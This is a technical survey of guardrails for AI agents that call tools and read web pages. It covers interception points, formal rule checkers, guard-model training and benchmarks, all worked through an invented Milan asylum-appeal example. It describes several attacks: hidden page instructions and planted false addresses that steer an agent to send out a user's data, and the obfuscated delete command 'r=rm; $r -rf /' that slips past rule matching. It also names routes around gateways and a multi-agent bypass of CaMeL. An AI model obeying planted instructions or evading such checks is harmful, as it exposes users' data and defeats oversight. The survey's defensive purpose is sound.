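# Guardrails for AI agents that call tools and retrieve documents: checking actions, checking facts, and testing the checks

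## What a guardrail on an agent has to check

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that passes, blocks or corrects the model's inputs and outputs. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an algorithm that takes a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. The written rules that a guardrail enforces are its *policy*. A chatbot's guardrail checks text, so the worst it can let through is bad text. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until a task is done. It can search the web, edit files and send emails, so its guardrail has to check more things, at more points in the process.

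### Guardrails for conversation

The early systems screened conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA toolkit that works as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write dialogue rules in a small language called Colang. The toolkit's input filter asks a language model whether the user's message looks malicious, and its output filter asks whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. On a balanced set of harmful and helpful requests, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful ones without the filters. With both filters, it blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones.

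Two months later, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) released Llama Guard, a classifier fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2 model. It reads a conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with the numbers of any categories violated. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A developer can swap in other categories by describing them in the model's input. Llama Guard also treats classifying the user's message and classifying the model's reply as separate tasks, which older tools for moderating online content did not.

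Neither a wrong date for a court appeal nor the deletion of a customer database falls under any of the six categories. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) illustrates the problem with deletion using the shell command `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on a machine. Yang argues that Llama Guard's verdict on this command depends on the surrounding text and not on the fact that the deletion can't be undone. He is promoting his own system, but the point follows from Llama Guard's design, since its input is a conversation and a list of categories, with no separate field for what a tool would do or whether the effect is reversible. Microsoft makes the same criticism of input and output classifiers in general when introducing its Agent Control Specification, a standard format for agent policies. It says they often receive isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run or what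 data the agent has already read.

The toolkits have since added more kinds of checks. NeMo Guardrails now also checks retrieved documents and tool calls, although NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* still lists input and output checks as the most common.

### The agent loop and a case from Milan

An agent's run goes roughly like this:

1. The user states a task.
2. The *harness*, the software around the model, sends the model the task along with a description of each available tool.
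3. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function with named arguments.
4. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model writes a final answer.

An agent's *trace* is the full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that collect information, such as a search or a file reader, and those that change something, such as an email sender or a command line. *Retrieval* means fetching documents from the web or a database and putting them in the model's input.

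*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an article by the open-source AI developer Mozilla.ai, describes a test scenario in which an Iranian in Milan, whose asylum claim has failed, asks how many days remain to appeal and where to find free legal aid and Farsi interpretation. Three language models gave figures of around 30 and 15 days, and their Farsi and English answers were inconsistent.

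In this example, an agent run by a charity replaces the chatbot. It has tools to search the web, read pages and send email. The agent searches, reads a page that lists deadlines and legal aid offices, tells the user a deadline, and proposes to email the user's name, phone number and case number to an address on that page. The question and the two figures are real, but the agent, the charity and the page are invented. The example does not depend on which figure, if either, is right under Italian law.

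### Five places to put a check

An *interception point* is a place in the loop where a guardrail can inspect what passes. The Milan agent has five.

| Interception point | What passes there in the Milan case | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The question about the deadline and legal aid | An attempt to misuse the agent (here there is none) |
| Tool descriptions | The text that tells the model what each tool does | Instructions that a tool's supplier has hidden in the text |
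| Proposed tool call | A request to send an email, with the address and the personal data as arguments | The recipient, the data, or the fact that nobody asked for an email |
| Tool result or retrieved document | The page with the deadline and the address | Hidden instructions, an outdated deadline, a false address |
| Final answer | The deadline, the office's details, perhaps a claim that the email went out | A false statement about the law or about the run itself |

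Vendors divide the agent loop into different checkpoints. Microsoft's specification has eight, because it adds the start and end of a session and separates what goes into the model from what the user typed. Its documentation for Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, lists four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The model also reads tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook because they look like configuration rather than input. Kim and colleagues classify malicious instructions in a tool's name or description as a separate type of attack, *tool poisoning*. agentgateway (2026), which makes a gateway that sits between agents and their tools, includes inspecting tool definitions in the check that runs before each call to the model.

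The retrieved page is the hardest of the five to check. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in retrieved text or a tool result to redirect the agent. For example, a line of white text on the legal aid page could instruct any AI reading it to send the user's file to a certain address. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from malicious data injection, in which the attacker plants false data but no instructions. An attacker could list their own address on the page as that of a free legal aid office. A detector that looks for instructions would find none, and the agent would still propose emailing the user's file to the attacker.

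When a guardrail steps in also determines what it can still prevent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a guardrail that reads the whole run but steps in only just before the final reply. The paper's reason is that checking every tool call would noticeably slow the interaction. Such a guardrail can catch a wrong deadline before the user reads it, but it can't stop the email, which has already been sent.

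A check covers only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them are covered by each of eight arrangements, ranging from no control to a monitor in the operating system's kernel. A gateway in front of the tool servers receives the full content of the calls that go through it, but misses any action that takes another path. If the Milan agent also had a command line, it could send the user's data over a direct network connection that bypasses the gateway. Five of the paths, including background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them ends, bypass every arrangement except the kernel monitor. That monitor records nearly everything but not the content, so it could record that the agent opened a connection but not that the message contained a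 case number. Most of these findings come from analysis rather than testing, because the standard test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths.

### Permitted, asked for, true

A guardrail on the Milan agent may have to check whether an action is permitted, whether it serves the user's request, and whether a statement is true. Each check needs different information, and a guardrail that does one well may be useless for the others.

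Whether an action is allowed depends on the policy, the action itself and often what the agent did earlier in the run. If the charity's policy lets the agent send personal data only to organisations on an approved list, the check needs the recipient's address and the list. Other checks also need the run's history. In an example from Microsoft, an agent can post a meeting summary to the messaging service Slack without a problem, but the same kind of call with the same credential becomes risky once the agent has read a document marked confidential. Traditional access control checks whether a credential may use a resource, but it cannot take into account what the agent has read.

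An action can be permitted and still not be part of the task. The user in Milan asked where to find legal aid. They did not ask the agent to send their case number there, and even if the office is on the approved list, they might have good reasons to make the first contact themselves. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, makes this distinction. Its guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, blocked as unrelated or blocked as unsafe. The reverse can also happen, when a user plainly asks for something that the policy forbids.

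Truth is harder to check, because the text under inspection does not contain the facts needed to judge it. Suppose a guardrail sees only the question and the agent's reply, and a legislature shortens a deadline from 30 days to 15. The reply "you have 30 days" is true the day before the change and false the day after. A guardrail with fixed rules or weights returns the same verdict on both days because its input is the same, so it is wrong on one of them. Adding the policy to the input helps only if somebody writes the current law into the policy and keeps it up to date.

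A text-only verdict on facts still has some value, because a guard model learned a good deal about the world in training and will often be right, particularly about facts that are old and widely repeated. It is less likely to be right about appeal deadlines, office addresses and the names of small charities, which are neither. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a later Mozilla.ai article, gives two examples of questions that careful reading cannot answer: whether a given NGO exists, and whether a law is current in a given jurisdiction. In the Milan test, one guardrail that could not search nevertheless described a reply as "clear, actionable, and factual".

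A guardrail needs evidence from outside the run to check an agent's statements about the world, but it can check statements about the run itself against the trace. For example, if the agent's final answer includes "I have sent your details to the office", the trace shows whether a call to the email tool went through.

The three questions also depend on each other. Whether the email is permitted depends on whether the address belongs to the legal aid office, which is a question of fact. An approved list answers that question in advance, but excludes every office that nobody thought to list. Under a looser rule, such as "personal data may go to legal aid organisations", the guardrail has to answer it when the call is made.

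### Supported by the page, or true

A guardrail that checks facts is usually given the documents that the agent retrieved as evidence. The check then measures *groundedness*, which is whether those documents support a statement, even if the documents are wrong. This differs from *factual accuracy*, which is whether the statement is true.

The fact-checking component of NeMo Guardrails is a clear example of the first. It prompts a language model to judge whether an evidence text entails the chatbot's reply, using only that text. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on pairs of true and subtly altered answers, and it was about 80% accurate at judging whether an answer agreed with the supplied text.

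In the Milan case, a statement's groundedness and its truth can easily differ. If the page gives 30 days and the agent repeats it, the statement is grounded, but it is false if the page is three years out of date and the law has changed. If the agent instead ignores the page and gives a figure from its training that happens to match the current law, the statement is true but ungrounded, and a groundedness check will flag it. Groundedness is most of what people want from a contract summary, but for a legal deadline it is a proxy for truth that is only as reliable as the page.

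NeMo Guardrails has another component for questions without retrieved text. It samples several answers from the model and checks whether they agree, on the theory that invented facts vary from sample to sample. If it had run on the Milan question, a mix of 30s and 15s would have been a useful warning, but it would not have shown which figure to give. Five samples that all gave the same outdated number would have passed.

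Checks of this kind require *provenance*, the record of which source or tool result a statement or an argument derives from. For the email, it would show that the address came from a web page and not from the user or the charity's list. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. The trace may show that the agent read the legal aid page just before it stated the deadline, even though the page contains nothing about deadlines.

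Dong and colleagues left accuracy out of their list of requirements for guardrails because they thought benchmarks of the model itself should measure it, but they included hallucination. Product support is also uneven. In June 2026, Microsoft's Foundry documentation listed a task adherence check, which concerns the second question, for both models and agents, but a groundedness check for models only.

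### Rules and guard models

A *rule-based check* applies fixed rules to tool names, arguments and the state of the system. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders, so before each tool call a rule checks the recipient's address and denies the call if the address is external. Such a check is fast, gives the same verdict every time and leaves a reason that an auditor can read. It goes wrong when the same action can be written in many ways. Yang's example is `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which stores the name of the delete command in a variable, so a rule that searches for the usual spelling misses it. It is also hard to see how a rule about arguments could determine whether the user in Milan wanted an email sent.

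A *guard model* is a guardrail that is itself a language model or a trained classifier. *Introducing any-guardrail*, also from Mozilla.ai, describes two kinds: small networks fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, and general language models that act as judges by following a written instruction. A judge can use the whole conversation to assess whether the email serves the request, but it can also misinterpret the conversation or give a different verdict on the next run. According to *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, most guard models were trained on the inputs and outputs of agentic systems, not their inner workings, and the two judges that Mozilla.ai tried on tool calls were unreliable.

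Systems often combine the two. Yang's system runs its rules first, sends the cases they leave ambiguous to a language model, and keeps the more severe of the two verdicts. In Microsoft's specification, classifiers and judges run first, and a rule then determines the decision from their findings. This order keeps the final step predictable, but if the rule relies on a judge's finding and that finding is wrong, the decision can be wrong too.

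### What a guardrail can do with a finding

Most guardrails return one of four verdicts: pass, block, correct, or ask a person. The names vary, and some systems add a warning, which in Yang's scheme still lets the action run.

Correction usually means that the guardrail returns feedback and the agent tries again. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent respond to a flagged tool call by refusing, if the request itself is harmful, or by proposing a revised call, which the guardrail checks again. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent can retry up to a set limit, after which the guardrail permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history. For the Milan email, a plausible correction is to ask the office about its opening hours and leave out the personal data. A guardrail can flag the "30 days" deadline as doubtful without knowing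 the right figure, but it has to find that figure to correct the deadline.

Asking a person makes the most sense before an action that is hard to reverse. OpenAI recommends pausing for approval before cancellations, edits, shell commands and similar side effects. Here the obvious person to ask is the user, who can say whether they want the email sent. But they asked about the deadline because they didn't know it, so they can't say whether it is right.

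A guardrail can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful or false cases that it lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless or true cases that it flags. Two more measures matter for agents. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the surrounding context changes, for instance when someone adds an irrelevant page to the guardrail's input. *Task success* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the guardrail in place. It matters because a guardrail that blocked every email and every date would have a miss rate of zero but would leave the user in Milan without an answer.

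The open problem is how to check actions and facts together. To judge the deadline or the address, a guardrail needs evidence from outside the conversation, but retrieving that evidence can bring in the same outdated or hostile pages that misled the agent. It is unclear how far a guardrail can rely on such pages without repeating their errors, or how to test whether it has repeated them.

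## Formal proofs about rules for tool calls

A developer can use proof to partly settle whether the Milan agent may send its email, but not any other question about the agent. A rule-based check computes its decision from inputs that the developer can list in advance: the arguments of the proposed call, facts about the system's state that do not come from the agent, and the history of earlier events. Because the computation is fixed, a proof about it can cover every possible input. Nobody can currently prove anything comparable about a guard model's judgement.

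### One rule for the Milan agent

Suppose the charity decides that the agent may not email personal data unless the user has confirmed the recipient. In logical notation:

```
email(r, b) ∧ personal(b) → ONCE confirmed(r)
```

Here *r* is the recipient's address, *b* is the body of the email, ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold". ONCE means something happened earlier. The check gets the address and the body from the call's arguments. To evaluate `personal(b)`, it also needs trusted state, such as the charity's own record of the user's name, phone number and case number, which it can search for in the text. To evaluate the last part, it needs the history.

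The rule already has a hole. If the user confirms the address and then changes their mind, ONCE still holds. A better version is:

```
email(r, b) ∧ personal(b) → ¬withdrawn(r) SINCE confirmed(r)
```

This version requires a confirmation with no withdrawal after it (¬ means "not"). The rule still has gaps. The charity has many users, so the confirmation has to come from this particular user, and a user who confirms an address has arguably not agreed to an unlimited number of emails to it. A proof that the software correctly enforces the first version would not have revealed any of these gaps.

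### How LEANGUARD decides a call

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check written in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Developers can therefore run the check and prove theorems about the same code.

The agent proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes rules, proofs or records of approval. LEANGUARD intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted. An adapter, which developers write for each application, then takes a snapshot of the application's database, validates the arguments and derives the facts the policy needs. Text inside a tool result never counts as evidence. If the legal aid page included a statement that the user had already agreed to share their file, it could still mislead the agent, but it would not satisfy the rule.

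Confirmation works in a similar way. The harness builds a proposal from the concrete action, its arguments and the details shown to the user. The user's approval covers only that proposal in that state of the database, and it can be used only once. This is stricter than the Milan rule, because approval of one email would not cover a second email to the same office.

LEANGUARD then evaluates the policy. Its rules can refer to the past through three operators: ONCE, SINCE and PREVIOUS, which concerns the event immediately before. A rule can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that involve the same person, conversation or resource. That solves the problem of another user's confirmation. The policy itself has three kinds of rules. A *permit* marks an action as one that the agent may take at all, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* rules an action out. They combine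 like this:

```
allow ⇔ at least one permit holds
        ∧ every applicable requirement holds
        ∧ no applicable forbid holds
        ∧ the evaluation produced no error
```

For the charity, a permit might cover the email tool, the confirmation rule would be a requirement, and a forbid might cover any address belonging to the government the user fled. The user's confirmation could not override the forbid. LEANGUARD denies any call that no permit covers.

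The condition about errors matters because rules can contain negations. For example, a rule may require that the recipient *not* be on a list of blocked addresses. If the list fails to load, a carelessly written program finds no match and lets the email through. LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error and denies the call.

After allowing a call, LEANGUARD records that the call is about to run, and only then runs it. If the email server times out and nobody can tell whether the message was sent, the record remains, so the agent cannot retry with the same approval.

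After a denial, LEANGUARD can return the names of the rules that failed and a hint in plain language, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The agent then has to fix the call itself. Sankar and colleagues also built a search that looks for a nearby call and proves that the policy allows it. They ran this search only on recorded denials, so no agent received a repaired call. Of 252 denials caused by argument values, the search repaired 88, taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method.

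A repair has to preserve what the user wanted, and a person has to define in advance which edits do that. In 18 of the repairs, the search replaced a travel certificate with a card as payment for a flight change. The policy allows this, but a customer might have wanted to use up the certificate.

### What the theorem covers

The program in LEANGUARD that evaluates rules could have bugs, so Sankar and colleagues used linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about the order of events, to write a separate definition of what a policy means. They proved that the program and the definition agree for every policy and every possible history. So if LEANGUARD returns "allow", the call, the evidence and the history satisfy the policy as defined in that logic. Lean checks these proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so the proofs don't delay calls.

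The proof implies that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the adapter reports the environment faithfully and every consequential call passes through LEANGUARD. The proof does not cover the wording of the hints, the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent, or the translation of a written policy into Lean.

### The trial on τ²-bench

τ²-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow a written policy while it helps a customer, whom a language model plays. Sankar and colleagues turned the parts of its retail, airline and telecom policies that a check on tools can enforce into 45 rules. They ran 278 tasks with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once without a guardrail, once with LEANGUARD giving a bare denial, and once with LEANGUARD giving feedback.

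The unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs, while no forbidden call ran with LEANGUARD. Seventeen of the 33 broke a rule about the sequence of steps, such as identifying the customer first, and 14 did not fit the current state of the order or account. The true total may be higher because the replay of the unguarded runs could not check whether the customer had consented.

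As Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, that zero is guaranteed because LEANGUARD runs only the calls its policy allows. A badly written policy would also have produced zero. The trial's real findings are how often unguarded agents broke the rules (in about 2% of runs) and how much enforcement reduced task completion. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the five models.

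| Domain | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (114 tasks) | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline (50 tasks) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| All (278 tasks) | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

The overall drop with bare denials is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the smaller drop with feedback is not (p = 0.21). The loss in retail was larger than the average, at about eight points with or without feedback. In a repeat with one of the models and four runs per task, retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each retail order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The rule stopped 158 calls, but its link to the lost tasks is a guess.

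Feedback did help agents recover: they met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% when they were told only that the action was denied. Both rates are low partly because recovery wasn't possible in 344 of the 1,613 cases, where the agent had already done the action or the policy ruled it out altogether. Trials of guard models that return feedback also raise the question of whether agents recover, but those models' verdicts aren't backed by proofs.

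How much enforcement reduces an agent's success on harmless tasks depends heavily on the policy. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues used a policy that let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction comes from the user, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect prompt injection fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of them required some change. On telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, it stayed at about 75%.

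### Order, triggers and the origin of data

Other systems enforce similar rules by different means. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules mainly concern the order of calls. One of their retail rules applies before the agent reads an order's details. The agent must already have looked up the user by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the user it found must own the order. The Milan rule would look roughly like this:

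```
Before(send_email(to = r, body = b), personal(b),
       confirm(recipient = s), s == r)
```

While the model is still generating a call, Agent-C translates its rules and the history into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.

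Agent-C also has an After rule, which can require, for example, that an agent later close any file it opens. A check cannot block an omission as it happens, so Agent-C allows a call as long as some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, the run ends in an error state. Agent-C's theorem is that every run that ends normally complies with the rules. If the charity required the agent to tell the user after every email it sent, Agent-C could detect a failure to do so but could not guarantee that the user was told.

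Kamath and colleagues also tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where they count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. By this measure, Agent-C raised the share of retail tasks completed from 25.5% to 53.3% with Qwen3-32B, and from 76.5% to 80.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a guardrail, the Qwen agent followed the policy in only 37.7% of retail tasks, so its completion rate could not have been higher than that. Sankar and colleagues measure task completion separately from compliance, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Agent-C also made the agent slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds, compared with 333 without a guardrail.

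The rule language AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is simpler. A rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Replacing "transfer" with "email" and "not family" with "not confirmed" gives the Milan rule. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a set action, or have the model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule's trigger and conditions all match, so it allows a call that no rule mentions, whereas LEANGUARD blocks it.

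Wang and colleagues define precisely what AgentSpec rules mean, but their evidence that the rules work is experimental. In tests on an agent that carries out household tasks through a robot, the rules cut hazardous outcomes to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 79% in one. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds. When Kamath and colleagues wrote the τ-bench policies as AgentSpec rules, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 84% of retail tasks and 79% of airline tasks. That comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, Agent-C, although AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

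As described so far, none of these rules depends on where the recipient's address came from. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does use this information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text such as web pages. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks which sources each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

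In the Milan example, the planning model might write a program that searches, has the quarantined model extract a deadline and an address, and reports both to the user. An instruction hidden in the page could not add an email to this plan, because the planning model never reads the page. But if the plan already included an email to an address listed on the page, an attacker could still choose that address. The policy would have to block such an email, for example by rejecting any recipient that derives from a web page unless the user has confirmed it.

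*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, with "comparable task performance". Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest, but they also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. One agent can include untrusted text in an instruction to another, which treats the whole instruction as its user's request. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. A version that keeps untrusted data apart from instructions as it passes between agents reduced this to 0.0%. It completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. They ran these tests without any policies on data, so the results show only whether an attacker can change the plan.

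### What the guarantees assume

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind its check for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, including that every change to the system passes through the check and that the context the check evaluates is complete. LEANGUARD and Agent-C need similar assumptions, and they also depend on a policy that expresses what its writers meant.

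Agent-C's published example shows how easily a formal policy can fail to capture the intended rule. A τ-bench rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, which Kamath and colleagues explain as one in the user's account. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Unless another rule or the tool itself checks who owns the card, the agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card. Agent-C's theorem would still hold, because it only concerns whether calls satisfy the formula. LEANGUARD's retail rules do require the card to be on the customer's account.

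Language models make the same kind of mistake when they write rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from examples and descriptions of risks. Some were too narrow, such as a rule for critical configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

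The τ²-bench trial gives some idea of the gap between a formal policy and the written one. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether each run broke the benchmark's written policy, and it flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with LEANGUARD and feedback. LEANGUARD had allowed every call in the latter group. In some cases the judge was wrong because it ignored database facts that justified the call. In others the agent had broken a requirement that nobody had translated into Lean, for example by transferring a customer to a human too early. The judge was also one of the models under test, so its rates are approximate.

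The state the check relies on can be wrong too. In the same trial, a language model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. One recorded approval left out the customer's payment limit. Agent-C's tests relied on a tool that records the user's approval in the history. If the agent can call that tool without asking the user, it can satisfy a confirmation rule without the user's consent. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' state, which is unlikely to hold for a busy shop's database. LEANGUARD addresses part of this problem by tying each approval to a particular version of the state.

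Finally, the theorem does not cover actions that never reach the check, such as a direct network connection from a command line, and measurements of deployed systems show how much such gaps matter. Even when a command does reach the check, its effects may be impossible to determine in advance, which is why LEANGUARD stopped 2,728 shell commands on DTap. A developer probably cannot have both a general command line and a guarantee about its effects.

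### Permitted but false

Suppose all these assumptions hold, but the legal aid page is three years out of date. LEANGUARD's verdict depends only on the proposed call, the evidence from trusted state and the history, none of which changes when Italian law does. So LEANGUARD, like a guardrail that sees only text, treats an email that mentions a deadline the same way whether or not the deadline is still right, and no theorem about how it computes its verdict can change that.

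The charity could add a rule that any deadline in an email must match a table of current deadlines. The proof would then guarantee that the email matches the table, but the table could still misstate the law.

The deadline is also more likely to reach the user in the agent's final answer, which LEANGUARD does not check because it is not a tool call. In the DTap trial, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD with feedback, all without it allowing a call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agents told people, such as wrong bill amounts, false claims about company policy and manipulated diagnoses. In customer-service and travel tasks where the attack needed only a reply, the attack success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

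Human approval does not solve the problem either. Some of LEANGUARD's DTap rules require a second party to review a message before the agent publishes it, but Sankar and colleagues note that this shows only that somebody approved the text, not that it is correct. If the address on the legal aid page belongs to an attacker, the user in Milan may well confirm it, which would satisfy the rule and let the agent send the email to the attacker.

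Tracking where data came from helps more here, because it shows that the address and the deadline came from a web page, which is a reason to check them. It doesn't show whether they are correct, since a correct deadline from the same page would have the same label.

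## Tests of guard models on recorded agent runs

A guard model has no theorem like LEANGUARD's, so developers have to estimate from examples how often it is right. Usually, people or language models label recorded traces, or single steps in them, as safe or unsafe, and the guard model's score depends on how often it matches those labels. The test is easy to repeat because no agent has to run, and developers can test every guardrail on the same cases.

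*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent runs, gives each completed trace a single verdict rather than labeling individual steps. A guard model that flagged the Milan email only after the email tool's confirmation appeared in the trace would still be scored as correct. To test whether a guard model can prevent the email, a benchmark has to stop the trace at the proposed call.

### One step of the Milan run

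Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, describe a guard model with 4 billion parameters that can judge either a completed trace or a single proposed call. For the Milan email, its input and output might look like this:

```
INPUT
request       How many days remain to appeal? Where can I find
              free legal aid and Farsi interpretation?
tools         search_web, read_page, send_email (with descriptions)
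history       search_web("asylum appeal Milan") → five links
              read_page(first link) → "30 days", an office's address
proposed      send_email(to = that address,
                         body = name, phone number, case number)

OUTPUT
verdict       unsafe
risk present  yes
type of risk  unreliable information
unsafe step   3
```

The fields follow StepGuard's design, and the values are made up. StepGuard reports the risk and the verdict separately because an agent can encounter a risk and handle it well. If the page contained a hidden instruction and the agent ignored it, StepGuard should report that a risk is present and the action is safe.

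A test compares the verdict with the stored label, and sometimes the type of risk too.

### From written checks to trained guards

The simplest guard model is a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Several systems from 2024 and early 2025 also used a general model but had it go through explicit checks.

GuardAgent, by Xiang and colleagues (2024), turns a written request into code that checks an agent's actions. The charity might write "do not email personal data to an address outside the approved list". A language model plans how to check this, consults similar cases stored in memory, and writes a short program that compares the recipient with the list. The program's result determines the verdict, but like the AgentSpec rules that o1 wrote, the program may not match what the charity meant.

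In ShieldAgent, a 2025 design by Zhaorun Chen, Kang and Li, a language model extracts rules that software can check from policy documents and groups them by the kind of action they concern. When an agent proposes sending an email, for example, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about emails, checks their conditions and combines the results into a verdict, giving some rules more weight than others.

AGrail (2025), by Weidi Luo and colleagues, updates its list of checks over time. One language model revises the checks that AGrail stored for similar actions, and a second carries them out. After a few emails, the charity's list might include a check that the user asked for the message. A mistaken check could stay on the list if nobody reviews it.

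More recent work often trains a smaller model to judge steps directly. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues built TS-Bench, a benchmark of labelled steps, and used reinforcement learning to train a guard model, TS-Guard. StepGuard takes the same approach with more varied training data.

### Training on steps that differ in one decision

Harmful steps are rare in real logs and expensive to label by hand, so Zheng and colleagues used a language model to generate them. The model plans a task with a single first unsafe action, then simulates both the agent and its tools. It also keeps everything before that action fixed and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it points out the risk and continues safely. Finally, the model writes a separate, harmless trace that uses the same tools.

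For the Milan agent, three traces would share the same search and page. The agent would then email the user's file in one, decline to send it in another, and in the third give the user the office's address and let the user contact it. In the harmless trace, the agent might send an email the user had requested, which should keep the guard model from learning that the email tool is itself dangerous.

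StepGuard first learned from 3,000 such examples. At that point it was right about 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. It then went through reinforcement learning on 4,000 more, with this reward for each answer:

```
reward = 0.5 × [verdict correct]
       + 0.5 × [verdict and type of risk both correct]
```

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. To reduce the imbalance, Zheng and colleagues measure the gap between accuracy on safe and unsafe cases during training and adjust how much each case counts:

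```
gap                      = accuracy on safe − accuracy on unsafe
weight of a safe case    = 1 + λ × max(−gap, 0)
weight of an unsafe case = 1 + λ × max(gap, 0)
```

λ sets the strength of the adjustment. (The full method also allows for a target gap and corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.) The false alarm rate fell from 30.7% to 21.6%, while the miss rate rose from 8.9% to 13.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave a false alarm rate of 24.7% and a miss rate of 11.7%, so the weighting mostly moved the balance between the two errors.

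StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on three benchmarks of complete traces, the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. It averaged 84.8% on two benchmarks of single steps, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4.

These averages combine very different results. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for chat text, scored 82.2% on the part of TS-Bench that covers openly harmful requests, while StepGuard scored 73.8%. Qwen3Guard, another chat classifier, was 71.1% accurate on the indirect prompt injection part, even though it correctly flagged no unsafe steps. Most of the steps were safe, so it could reach that score by labeling almost every step safe.

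### How TraceSafe-Bench breaks a good run

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from successful runs and inserted faults. Five language models attempted multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and the team kept only the runs that executed perfectly. At each tool's first use in a run, a check determined whether a given fault could plausibly occur there. If it could, a fixed program inserted the fault, sometimes using wording from a language model, and cut off the rest of the recorded run.

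Because the code controls the edit, the benchmark records exactly where the fault is and what kind it is. It has 90 traces for each of 12 risks.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A malicious instruction in a tool's description; a malicious instruction in a tool result |
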